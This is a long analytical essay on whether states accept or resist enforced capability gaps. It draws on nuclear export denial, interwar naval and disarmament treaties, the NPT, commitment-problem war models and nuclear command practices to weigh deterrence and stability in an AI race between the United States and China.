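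Miller tested this using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions rarely worked once a programme was under way. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, counts three successes in 22 cases, or 14%. But after 1976, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a programme, whether or not they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen programmes began between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since.

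A selection problem arises when the cases available for study differ systematically from the ones that are missing. Suppose 20 states consider building a bomb, and 12 decide against it after being threatened with sanctions. The other eight start programmes, and sanctions later stop one. Someone who studies only the programmes counts one success in eight, while someone who studies all 20 states counts 13 successes. But perhaps six of the 12 would have decided against the bomb anyway, in which case sanctions and the threat of them changed only seven decisions. The true figure depends on what the 12 states would have done without the threat, which nobody observed. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares studying only the programmes to judging speed limits by the number of fines while ignoring drivers who slow down.

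The same problem can make denial seem to provoke more programmes than it does. Suppose suppliers refuse a technology to ten capable states that would have tried to build it anyway. If eight succeed, the refusal will appear to have driven them to it. Britain had approved its reactor eight months before the Atomic Energy Act, and China had decided on a bomb four years before the Soviet letter. To show that denial provokes a programme, a historian would need to compare the refused states with similar states that wanted the technology as much but could buy it. Such states are hard to find because suppliers tend to refuse the ones whose determination worries them.

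Selection also makes the slowdown Hymans reports harder to attribute to controls. Of the ten projects launched from 1970 on, six began in the 1970s. The other four belonged to North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which depended on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deterred well-connected and well-governed states from starting projects, the remaining projects would be slow on average even if controls had no effect on any of them. South Korea, which Hymans counts among the failures, stopped because its protector insisted.

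The reviewers also point out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at almost the same time as the American laws, which makes their effects hard to separate. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan during the 1970s and finds little reason for optimism about them. Andrew Coe adds that Moscow also wanted to limit the spread of the bomb and restrained its own allies. Nuclear denial therefore had the support of the leading state's main rival, which a coalition lacks when that rival is its target.

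Coe also disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan did not stop their nuclear weapons programs in return for American benefits, but both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. States have no reason to change course if they expect a reward or a denial to continue regardless. Miller (2019) therefore urges Washington to make relief from sanctions prompt and meaningful once a state has agreed to limits. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024), he counts one new nuclear power every seven years on average. He expects American sanctions to become less effective as states learn to protect their economies and stop trusting Washington to keep its promises.

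### What separates delay from defeat

For a state denied technology, the size of its economy matters more than its wealth per person. A poor but very large country can reach Kroenig's threshold for industrial capacity because the threshold is based on total steel and electricity. China in 1960 and India in 1974 had low average incomes, but each could gather enough engineers and factories for a few projects that its leaders cared about, whereas Libya had more money than it could use. None of the large states in these cases stopped pursuing the technology it had been denied, although the Soviet Union came close in computing when it settled for copying IBM.

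Protection by an ally is the most common reason states give up seeking the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had the industry to build one and faced threatening neighbours, but they relied for their security on the United States, which could threaten to withdraw its protection. In Kroenig's data, a defence pact with a nuclear power lowers the yearly chance of acquiring the bomb by about 83%, though the estimate is only weakly significant and the effect fades among states that already have a programme. A coalition has no such leverage over an excluded great power, because that state provides its own defence and the coalition's guarantee protects its neighbours.

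How quickly a state overcomes denial depends in large part on whether it can rebuild tacit know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. British scientists brought this know-how home from Los Alamos, and Soviet instructors left some of it in China. Britain and China each had a bomb within about six years of being denied help. India had no such start with cryogenic engines and took 20 years. Denial therefore works best when it begins before the target's engineers have trained with the leader's and covers production methods as well as finished goods.

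These cases are fairly encouraging for a temporary gap but offer much less support for a permanent one. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and five of the six completed intervals were longer than that, even if denial accounts for only part of each. CoCom kept the Soviet bloc behind in computing for four decades, but the bloc's economy was unusually bad at turning inventions into products. Where a large state ran its projects well and pursued a fixed goal, denial delayed success by years but did not prevent it.

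## Whether states accept permanent inferiority or resist it

Several twentieth-century treaties wrote a capability gap into law. The victors of the First World War forced Germany to disarm. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a smaller navy than the United States and Britain, and almost every country without nuclear weapons has since promised not to build any. These treaties are better evidence about permanent gaps than export bans are, because each government could read in the text what rank it was accepting.

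### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. On 6 February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of the five countries' capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much.

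Japanese naval planners had wanted a fleet 70% the size of America's because they thought an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender to win. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, and at 60% it would be 67% larger.

Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would do worse without a treaty. The navy was already taking about a third of the national budget, and the United States could outbuild Japan and was the only country that could have lent it the money for a large war. In return, the three Pacific powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet would have to fight far from any large base, so Japan could feel fairly safe in its own waters. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's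 telegrams, and the American delegates knew that Japan would settle for 60% if they held firm.

The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the competition moved to cruisers. By 1930 Japan had built or begun twelve heavy cruisers, several over the limit of 10,000 tons. It also invested in submarines, large destroyers and aircraft, and designed the carrier Ryūjō to be just small enough to escape the limit on carriers. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but not to the smallest warships. Japan then put heavy weapons on torpedo boats of about 600 tons. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 of its crew died. The navy found that many of its newer ships were top-heavy and had to alter them. In this case, a limit on the weaker side did lead to more dangerous engineering, though it was Japan's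 own sailors who were endangered.

The ratio also became a political grievance. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed it in Washington, led a "Fleet Faction" of officers against the "Treaty Faction" that defended the agreements. After the government overruled the naval staff and signed the London treaty, a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, and in May 1932 naval officers killed a later prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. The Fleet Faction then pushed the treaties' supporters into retirement. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, but they refused. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

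Leaving the treaty did not make Japan stronger relative to the United States, because the treaty had restrained the United States too. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one but would fall to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The United States had also cut off Japan's oil after Japanese troops entered southern Indochina. Japan attacked in December 1941. It had lived with a fixed gap for more than a decade and rejected it partly for reasons of status, but it went to war when it expected the gap to widen quickly.

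### Germany's secret rearmament

Germany had no say in the limits on its military. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, poison gas and submarines. The limits had no end date. Under the treaty, German disarmament was meant to make it possible for all nations to limit their weapons, and Germans complained for years that the victors had not limited theirs.

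The German army started evading the treaty almost at once, and it found a partner in Soviet Russia, which the other powers also shunned. The two countries restored relations at Rapallo in April 1922. Germany wanted places to train where Allied inspectors could not go, and the Soviet Union wanted German technology and instruction. From 1925 German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow. There were other sites for testing poison gas and teaching tank warfare. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the cooperation, but the Allies still withdrew their inspectors from Germany the following month.

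The secret programme produced few weapons, and Lipetsk had trained only about 120 fighter pilots when it closed in 1933. But the programme preserved skills that Germany would otherwise have lost, and Hitler's government could build on them when it rearmed on a large scale. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% the size of its own, and Hitler renounced that agreement too in 1939.

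The Versailles limits on Germany's military lasted only while the victors were willing to enforce them. They also gave Germany and Soviet Russia, both excluded powers, a reason to help each other. A coalition that denies the same technology to more than one capable state should expect those states to help each other too.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the government, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the controls were working.

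Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with all countries banning and destroying atomic weapons before discussing controls. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody could carry it out without Soviet agreement.

Each government wanted the other to take the harder-to-reverse step first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own bomb project while the American bombs still existed. Even after complete disarmament, Americans would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not, which would have given the United States an advantage if the system later collapsed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no means of detecting a secret Soviet project. Stalin had ordered an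 all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945 and might have refused any plan, so the case does not show that a fairer order of steps would have worked.

### What countries without the bomb received

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the most successful agreement to preserve a capability gap. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material.

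In return, these members gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the weapons states promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. For many countries, the most valuable benefit was probably that their neighbours also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state gives up much less by going without the bomb if its local rival does too.

Germany, Italy and others objected to an unlimited commitment, so the negotiators gave the treaty a term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to continue. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Any member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Countries thus accepted a lower status for a trial period, with a way out, before they agreed to it indefinitely.

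India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Each of these states had dangerous enemies and no ally it trusted to protect it.

The treaty is weaker evidence about great powers, because it gave the higher rank to all five leading military powers of its time. It did not require the Soviet Union or China to stay behind the United States. The closest case of a great power voluntarily accepting a lower rank is Japan, which was bound by the Washington treaty until the end of 1936.

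### Why a weakening state might attack

A state can have good reason to start a war it will probably lose if it expects its position to get much worse otherwise. Japan's attack on a country with several times its industrial output may therefore have been less irrational than it looks.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight. Because war is costly, some division of what they are fighting over would nearly always leave both better off. He found two explanations that fit rational leaders. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes a case in which both states would welcome a guarantee that the rising one will not exploit its future strength, but both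 know the guarantee would be worthless once that state dominates. The same problem can undo a technology-sharing bargain.

In a simple model, a leader and an excluded state divide something worth 1 in each period, such as trade or political influence. Later benefits count for less, with a discount factor of 0.9, so owning the whole amount forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Either state can start a war, which lowers each side's payoff by 0.5 and gives the winner everything from then on. The excluded state has a 0.4 chance of winning today, but only a 0.1 chance from the next period onwards.

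If the excluded state fights now, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.5, or 3.5. If it does not fight, the leader can give it at most this period's entire value, which is 1. From the next period, it can demand only what it could win by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5, or 0.5. That is worth 0.45 today, so the best peace offer is worth 1.45. Because this is less than 3.5, the excluded state attacks even though it has a 60% chance of losing.

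Both sides could do better than war. The leader can expect 5.5 from a war now. If it instead gave the excluded state 0.4 in every period, the excluded state would have 4 in total and the leader 6. But once the excluded state was weak, the leader could cut the amount to 0.05, and the excluded state would gain no more than that by fighting.

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Fighting now | Best peace offer | Excluded state's choice |
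|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.45 | attacks |
| Each period is worth 0.15 instead of 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | waits |
| War costs 3.5 instead of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | waits |
| Chance of winning falls only to 0.35 | 3.5 | 3.7 | waits |
| Leader can guarantee 0.3 in every later period | 3.5 | 3.7 | waits |

The excluded state waits rather than fights only if the losses from war become about six times as large or the stakes shrink to about a sixth. Either way, it gets nothing after the first period because it could no longer gain by fighting, and it keeps the peace only because resistance would be worse. A credible promise gives it a better outcome. If it receives the best possible offer in the first period, a guaranteed share of only about 28% in later periods is enough for it to wait.

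The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the excluded state's chance fell by 0.05 per period, it would still end at 0.1 after six periods, but the leader could offer enough at every step to keep the peace. More generally, Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power. One kind is a dispute over something that affects future bargaining power, such as strategic territory.

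The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous of these shifts usually result from a decision to arm, for example by starting a nuclear programme. If rivals can see the programme in time, the threat of attack usually prevents it, because a state gains little from a programme that provokes an attack before it is finished. War is more likely when rivals cannot tell whether a state is arming. One state may then build in secret, and another may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

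### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear a similar risk in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they think states could use it to deter each other.

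"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. They would start with covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to make the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that states make the arrangement more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

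MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tests the forecast by breaking it into three claims:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China would attack or sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months (60%).
- The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

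Multiplying these percentages gives about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI by at least six months. The percentages are personal judgements. Delaney also treats the claims as largely independent, but accepts that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate.

### Detection and thresholds

A state can deter a rival's bid for dominance only if it notices the bid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would often misjudge whether a rival is making one. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centres, but not a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years. A government could miss a real breakthrough in the same way. It could also see China stockpiling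 chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack.

Better spying would help only partly, because agents who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods. So each side has a reason to keep the other's agents out, even if both would be safer with more information. This secrecy makes a mistaken attack more likely, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory.

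Governments must also agree on what they are looking for. Wildeford, comparing nuclear and AI deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear strike is a clear event. Hendrycks has suggested that the threshold for AI be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI's share of research grows gradually, so a leader could approach the threshold in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time anyone was sure the leader had crossed it, there might be too little time to respond.

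MIRI would prefer a much earlier threshold, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These activities are easier to watch, but a threshold that early would put ordinary commercial AI at risk of attack and delay its benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can be vague and still work. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. They also cite projections that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They answer the detection problem by arguing that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it also means that MAIM depends on the transparency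 it is supposed to bring about. As MIRI points out, a state would have to threaten an attack to win inspections, but without inspections it could not tell when to carry out the threat.

### Whether sabotage would work, and where it would lead

If a cyberattack spoils a training run, the developer can restart from a saved copy. It can also switch machines off before malicious code reaches them all. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had seen, China and the United States commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued AI development more slowly. These were only a few exercises, but they suggest that states could come to accept sabotage as routine and continue despite it.

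Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection from Iskander Rehman and two other RAND researchers. If a state gives up its AI project to avoid an attack, it loses what the attack would have destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They add that the state might choose safer methods if rivals threatened only projects that used the riskiest ones.

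An attacker could strengthen its threat by promising to destroy more than the AI project, but this would raise the risk of a wider war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that if better defences made AI projects hard to sabotage in secret, a rival could stop them only with missiles. Delaney thinks China would start with small attacks, which would leave time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues add that Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

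Researchers therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. MAIM works best if they stay vulnerable, and Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that MAIM's supporters might favour. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for making the AI industry resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking it. The worked example partly supports resilience. If better protection cut the chance of a successful attack today from 0.4 to below about 0.2, the excluded state would do better to wait. But it would still grow weaker while it waited, and it might see the protective work as preparation for a bid for dominance.

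### How much an excluded state would really lose

The argument for preventive attack depends on the excluded state expecting its power to collapse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to human-level AI, assumes such a collapse. A nuclear power can usually wait safely because its ability to retaliate protects it. In the model's nuclear case, leaving out a fixed cost, a state with a 50% chance of destroying its enemy's arsenal should strike only if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from a failed strike. If the chance is 10%, the gain must be more than nine times the loss. In the model's AI race, the loser has no such protection. The winner dominates completely if its AI works as intended, and everyone suffers if it does not, so neither side can safely wait.

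In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right at the first attempt, without testing the plan. The defender could move its missiles at random or add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling small bombs into its enemy's cities. A state without advanced AI could therefore still resist invasion and most forms of coercion.

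If Fearon is right, China has much less at stake than in the MAIM scenario and a war would harm it far more, and both are reasons to wait. His argument is strongest about conquest. It is less reassuring for a government that fears economic decline or internal subversion, and Fearon himself expects AI to make propaganda and mass subversion worse.

In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if the strike were impossible. But he also describes a reason for Chinese leaders to want American research to continue. They might plan to let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then obtain the results by espionage and use them more effectively, which they couldn't do if they bombed the laboratories.

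### Promises a stronger leader might keep

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They call the feared outcome "trampling", in which the United States uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival.

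A government can stake its reputation on the promise by making it publicly. But if breaking the promise brought world dominance, the damage to its reputation would matter little by comparison. A sincere government can also be replaced by one with other aims, as happened in Japan between 1922 and 1934, and holding great power may change people's aims. Patell and Guest therefore also look for measures that would make it difficult in practice to trample other countries. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AI models behave. Delaney describes a strict version, in which the models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Foreign governments would need some way to check that the models had this rule.

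Patell and Guest think that the promise would be very hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain decisive power. Real governments would be less sure. An adversary may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. In the worked example, the excluded state waits if it thinks its chance of collapse is less than about 24% and it receives the best possible offer today. If it gave each of the three conditions a 60% chance and treated them as independent, it would put its chance of collapse at about 22%. A modest increase in trust could then be enough to prevent an attack.

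A promise is easier to give when the gap is temporary, because an adversary that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until then. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that both countries combine restraint and assurances with resilience. The 1922 bargain over bases had some of the same features. Japan could see for itself whether the United States was fortifying Guam and the Philippines, and as long as it was not, the American navy would have found it hard to attack Japan, whatever Washington intended.

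## Weapon safety in weaker and isolated nuclear states

Nuclear states have had to guard against accidents since 1945, and some have been poor, militarily weaker than their rivals or cut off from foreign laboratories. No other dangerous technology has so long a record of how weakness affects a government's caution. The comparison with AI is loose, because the record mostly concerns finished weapons, while many of the dangers of AI arise as developers build and release new systems. But in both cases, a government that fears a stronger rival has to decide how much safety to give up to avoid defeat.

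### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it gives the order and never to work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. If a government stores its warheads apart from its missiles, or makes crews wait for a code from the capital, a rogue officer or a faulty switch is less likely to start a war. But this also gives an enemy that strikes first a better chance of preventing retaliation, since it may only need to destroy the store or kill the few people who know the code.

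An invented example shows why fear of attack pushes a government to loosen control of its nuclear weapons. Suppose only the national leader can release the weapons. In a crisis, there is a 5% chance that the enemy attacks, hoping to kill the leader before any order goes out, and a 0.1% chance that someone fires without orders. If the leader lets commanders fire on their own judgement, the chance of an attack falls to 1%, but the chance of an unordered launch rises to 2%. The combined risk drops from about 5% to 3%, so the leader gives up control. If the chance of an enemy attack had been only 1% to begin with, looser control would have raised the combined risk from about 1% to at least 2%. The leader may also care less about an unordered launch than this sum implies, because most of its first victims would live in the other country.

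A state that can afford hidden missiles and communications that survive an attack can keep tight control of its nuclear weapons without much fear of losing them. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point, whether in peacetime, early in a crisis, or only with the order to launch. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, considers giving forces this ability early in a crisis especially dangerous, because it makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses a recognised red line.

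The United States was the clearest case of a state authorising nuclear use in advance during peacetime. President Eisenhower had given some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, even though in 1960 the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* draws a parallel with cyberattacks, which may also move too fast for defenders to wait for permission. American bombers flew with live bombs through much of the 1960s, and the flights ended only after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. The strongest nuclear powers still keep the most weapons ready to fire. In January 2026, 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in Brussels Signal's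 *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026).

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation. In the 1970s their engineers began work on Perimeter, a system to make sure the order would go out anyway. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) revealed it to American newspaper readers and described a test on 13 November 1984, when the Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. The system entered service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

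ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* outlines how it worked, drawing on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had helped to build it:

1. Officials switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shocks in the ground, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detected an attack, the system tried to contact the political and military leaders.
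4. If nobody answered, the power to retaliate passed to a small crew in a bunker.

The crew could then launch command missiles, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the design had safeguards and left the last decision to a person, so it is better described as "semi-automatic", although Blair wrote of thousands of warheads launching automatically.

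Fear of attack led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, which plausibly both raised and lowered the risk of a nuclear war started by a false alarm. A false reading during a communications failure could have left a few officers to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Yarynich, however, thought the system made Soviet leaders more patient. A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles has only minutes to fire or risk losing the chance. If that leader knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, it is safer to wait and find out whether the warning is real. Nobody can say which effect was larger because, as far as outsiders know, the system never faced a real attack or a serious false alarm.

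The Soviet Union also had more nuclear warheads than the United States by the mid-1980s, so inferiority alone doesn't explain the case. Soviet leaders worried that accurate American missiles could quickly reach their command posts, and a larger stockpile didn't protect the few people who could order its use.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Narang's *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) explains why smaller nuclear powers differ in how they handle their weapons. A state with a reliable protector can use its weapons mainly to draw that protector into a crisis. A state without one is likely to threaten nuclear use against invading troops early in a war if a nearby enemy has a much stronger army. If it faces no such army, it can more easily promise to use its weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack.

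During the 1980s, Pakistan could count on American support because Washington needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In October 1990, after those forces had left, the United States cut off most aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan still faced a much larger Indian army. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistan settled on a plan to use them first if India invaded, and it later built Nasr, a short-range missile for battlefield use.

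A threat of this kind works only if the weapons are ready before Indian tanks overrun them. According to Narang, Pakistan seems to keep its warheads and missiles apart under strict central control in peacetime. Early in a crisis, it would probably assemble them and send them towards the front, where the crews might be physically able to fire without a code. If India then cut their communications, each officer commanding a Nasr unit could end up setting his own threshold for using nuclear weapons. These officers would be handling live nuclear weapons during a war, perhaps for the first time. Narang infers much of this from Pakistan's strategy because the actual procedures are among the country's most closely guarded secrets.

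Pakistan is ready to loosen control over its nuclear weapons because its army is weaker than India's, its warning times are short and it has no protector. Nuclear inferiority explains little of this readiness, since Pakistan's arsenal has been about as large as India's for years. American sanctions contributed to the lack of a protector. Washington meant them to stop Pakistan's weapons programme, but they also removed a reason for Pakistan to leave its weapons unassembled in a crisis and wait for outside help.

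North Korea is poor and isolated, its arsenal is tiny beside the American one, and its leader could lose contact with his missile units in the first minutes of a war. Narang wrote in 2019 that it would not be irrational for Kim Jong Un to plan a very early release of weapons or a system like Perimeter. In 2022 North Korea passed a law that calls for an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Outsiders don't know whether its forces could carry out such a strike, and the law may be partly a bluff to discourage an attempt on Kim's life.

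### China's long restraint

China is the main evidence that a state with a much weaker arsenal can still handle it cautiously. For decades it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, while the United States had thousands of warheads. China still stored its warheads separately from its missiles and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Narang treats it as an extreme case, a state prepared to absorb a nuclear attack before giving its missile units the ability to fire.

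He suggests two reasons. No foreign army seriously threatened to conquer China, so it did not need nuclear weapons to stop an invasion. Its leaders may also have cared more about controlling their own armed forces than about responding quickly. They accepted some risk that the arsenal would fail to fire at all because they believed even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attacker.

China was less cautious at times in the 1960s. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory to prove that the two worked together, as the Soviet Union had done ten years earlier. In October 1969, when Chinese leaders feared a Soviet attack, Defence Minister Lin Biao put the armed forces on high alert, apparently without Mao's approval. China's restraint therefore weakened when its leaders saw an immediate threat, although the size of its arsenal had hardly changed.

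In 2006, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that the United States was close to being able to destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a surprise first strike. Supporters of American superiority might welcome this, since a rival that could lose its arsenal has good reason to avoid a confrontation. But Lieber and Press expected Russia and China to respond by building more weapons, keeping them at higher alert and adopting hair-trigger plans for retaliation. They warned that the risk of accidental nuclear war could then rise to levels not seen for decades.

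### China's move towards launch on warning

Launching on warning means firing back while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) estimates that China probably made progress towards this in 2024, under the name "early warning counterstrike". China's satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. In December 2024, China fired several missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The department also thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the missile silos in three new fields.

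A missile from the American mainland takes roughly half an hour to reach China, so Chinese leaders might have 20 minutes or so to check a warning and decide how to respond, and much less if the missile came from a submarine. Warning systems sometimes give false alarms. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite network reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. American computers had also produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980. A country new to early warning will have less experience of such errors, though Russia could share what it has learned with China. Baev (2026) notes that in 2019 Vladimir Putin named the Chinese warning system as an area for cooperation.

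Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, doubt that China has formally changed its posture. They estimate that it has about 620 warheads and still stores nearly all of them apart from the launchers. They found no widespread loading of the new silos in satellite images, although loading could have happened unseen. The exercises and satellites might only be meant to let China disperse its forces and fire quickly once a crisis has begun. President Xi's purge of the missile force also makes him less likely to give officers live warheads in peacetime. Corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly, which shows that weapons can be unreliable for purely domestic reasons.

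Kristensen and colleagues add that a bigger arsenal could make Chinese leaders calmer. Suppose an attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each missile in its silo. If China has 20 missiles, the chance that at least one survives is only about a third. If it fills all 320 silos in the new fields, about six should survive on average, and the chance that none does is well under 1%. China could then wait out an attack and would have less need to launch on warning.

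So far China appears to want both the larger force and the faster response. Lieber and Press were right about the direction of change, though the large silo fields appeared about 14 years after their article. A state kept behind in AI could also tolerate inferiority for a long time and then respond on a large scale, so its early restraint would not show that it had accepted its position.

### Inferiority, vulnerability and isolation

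These cases mix three conditions that affect safety differently. A state is inferior if it has fewer or worse weapons than its rival, vulnerable if an attack could destroy its ability to respond, and isolated if it has little contact with foreign experts and suppliers.

| State and period | Fewer nuclear weapons than its main rival? | Main fear | Isolated? | How it handled its weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
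| United States, around 1960 | no | surprise attack on bases and leaders | no | advance permission to fire, bombers in the air |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | no | loss of its leaders | partly | tight control, with Perimeter in reserve |
| China, 1980s to 2010s | yes, by far | little immediate fear | decreasingly | warheads in storage |
| Pakistan, since 1998 | no | invasion by a larger army | partly | storage in peacetime, early release in a crisis |
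| North Korea today | yes, by far | loss of its leader and arsenal | yes | a law providing for automatic retaliation |

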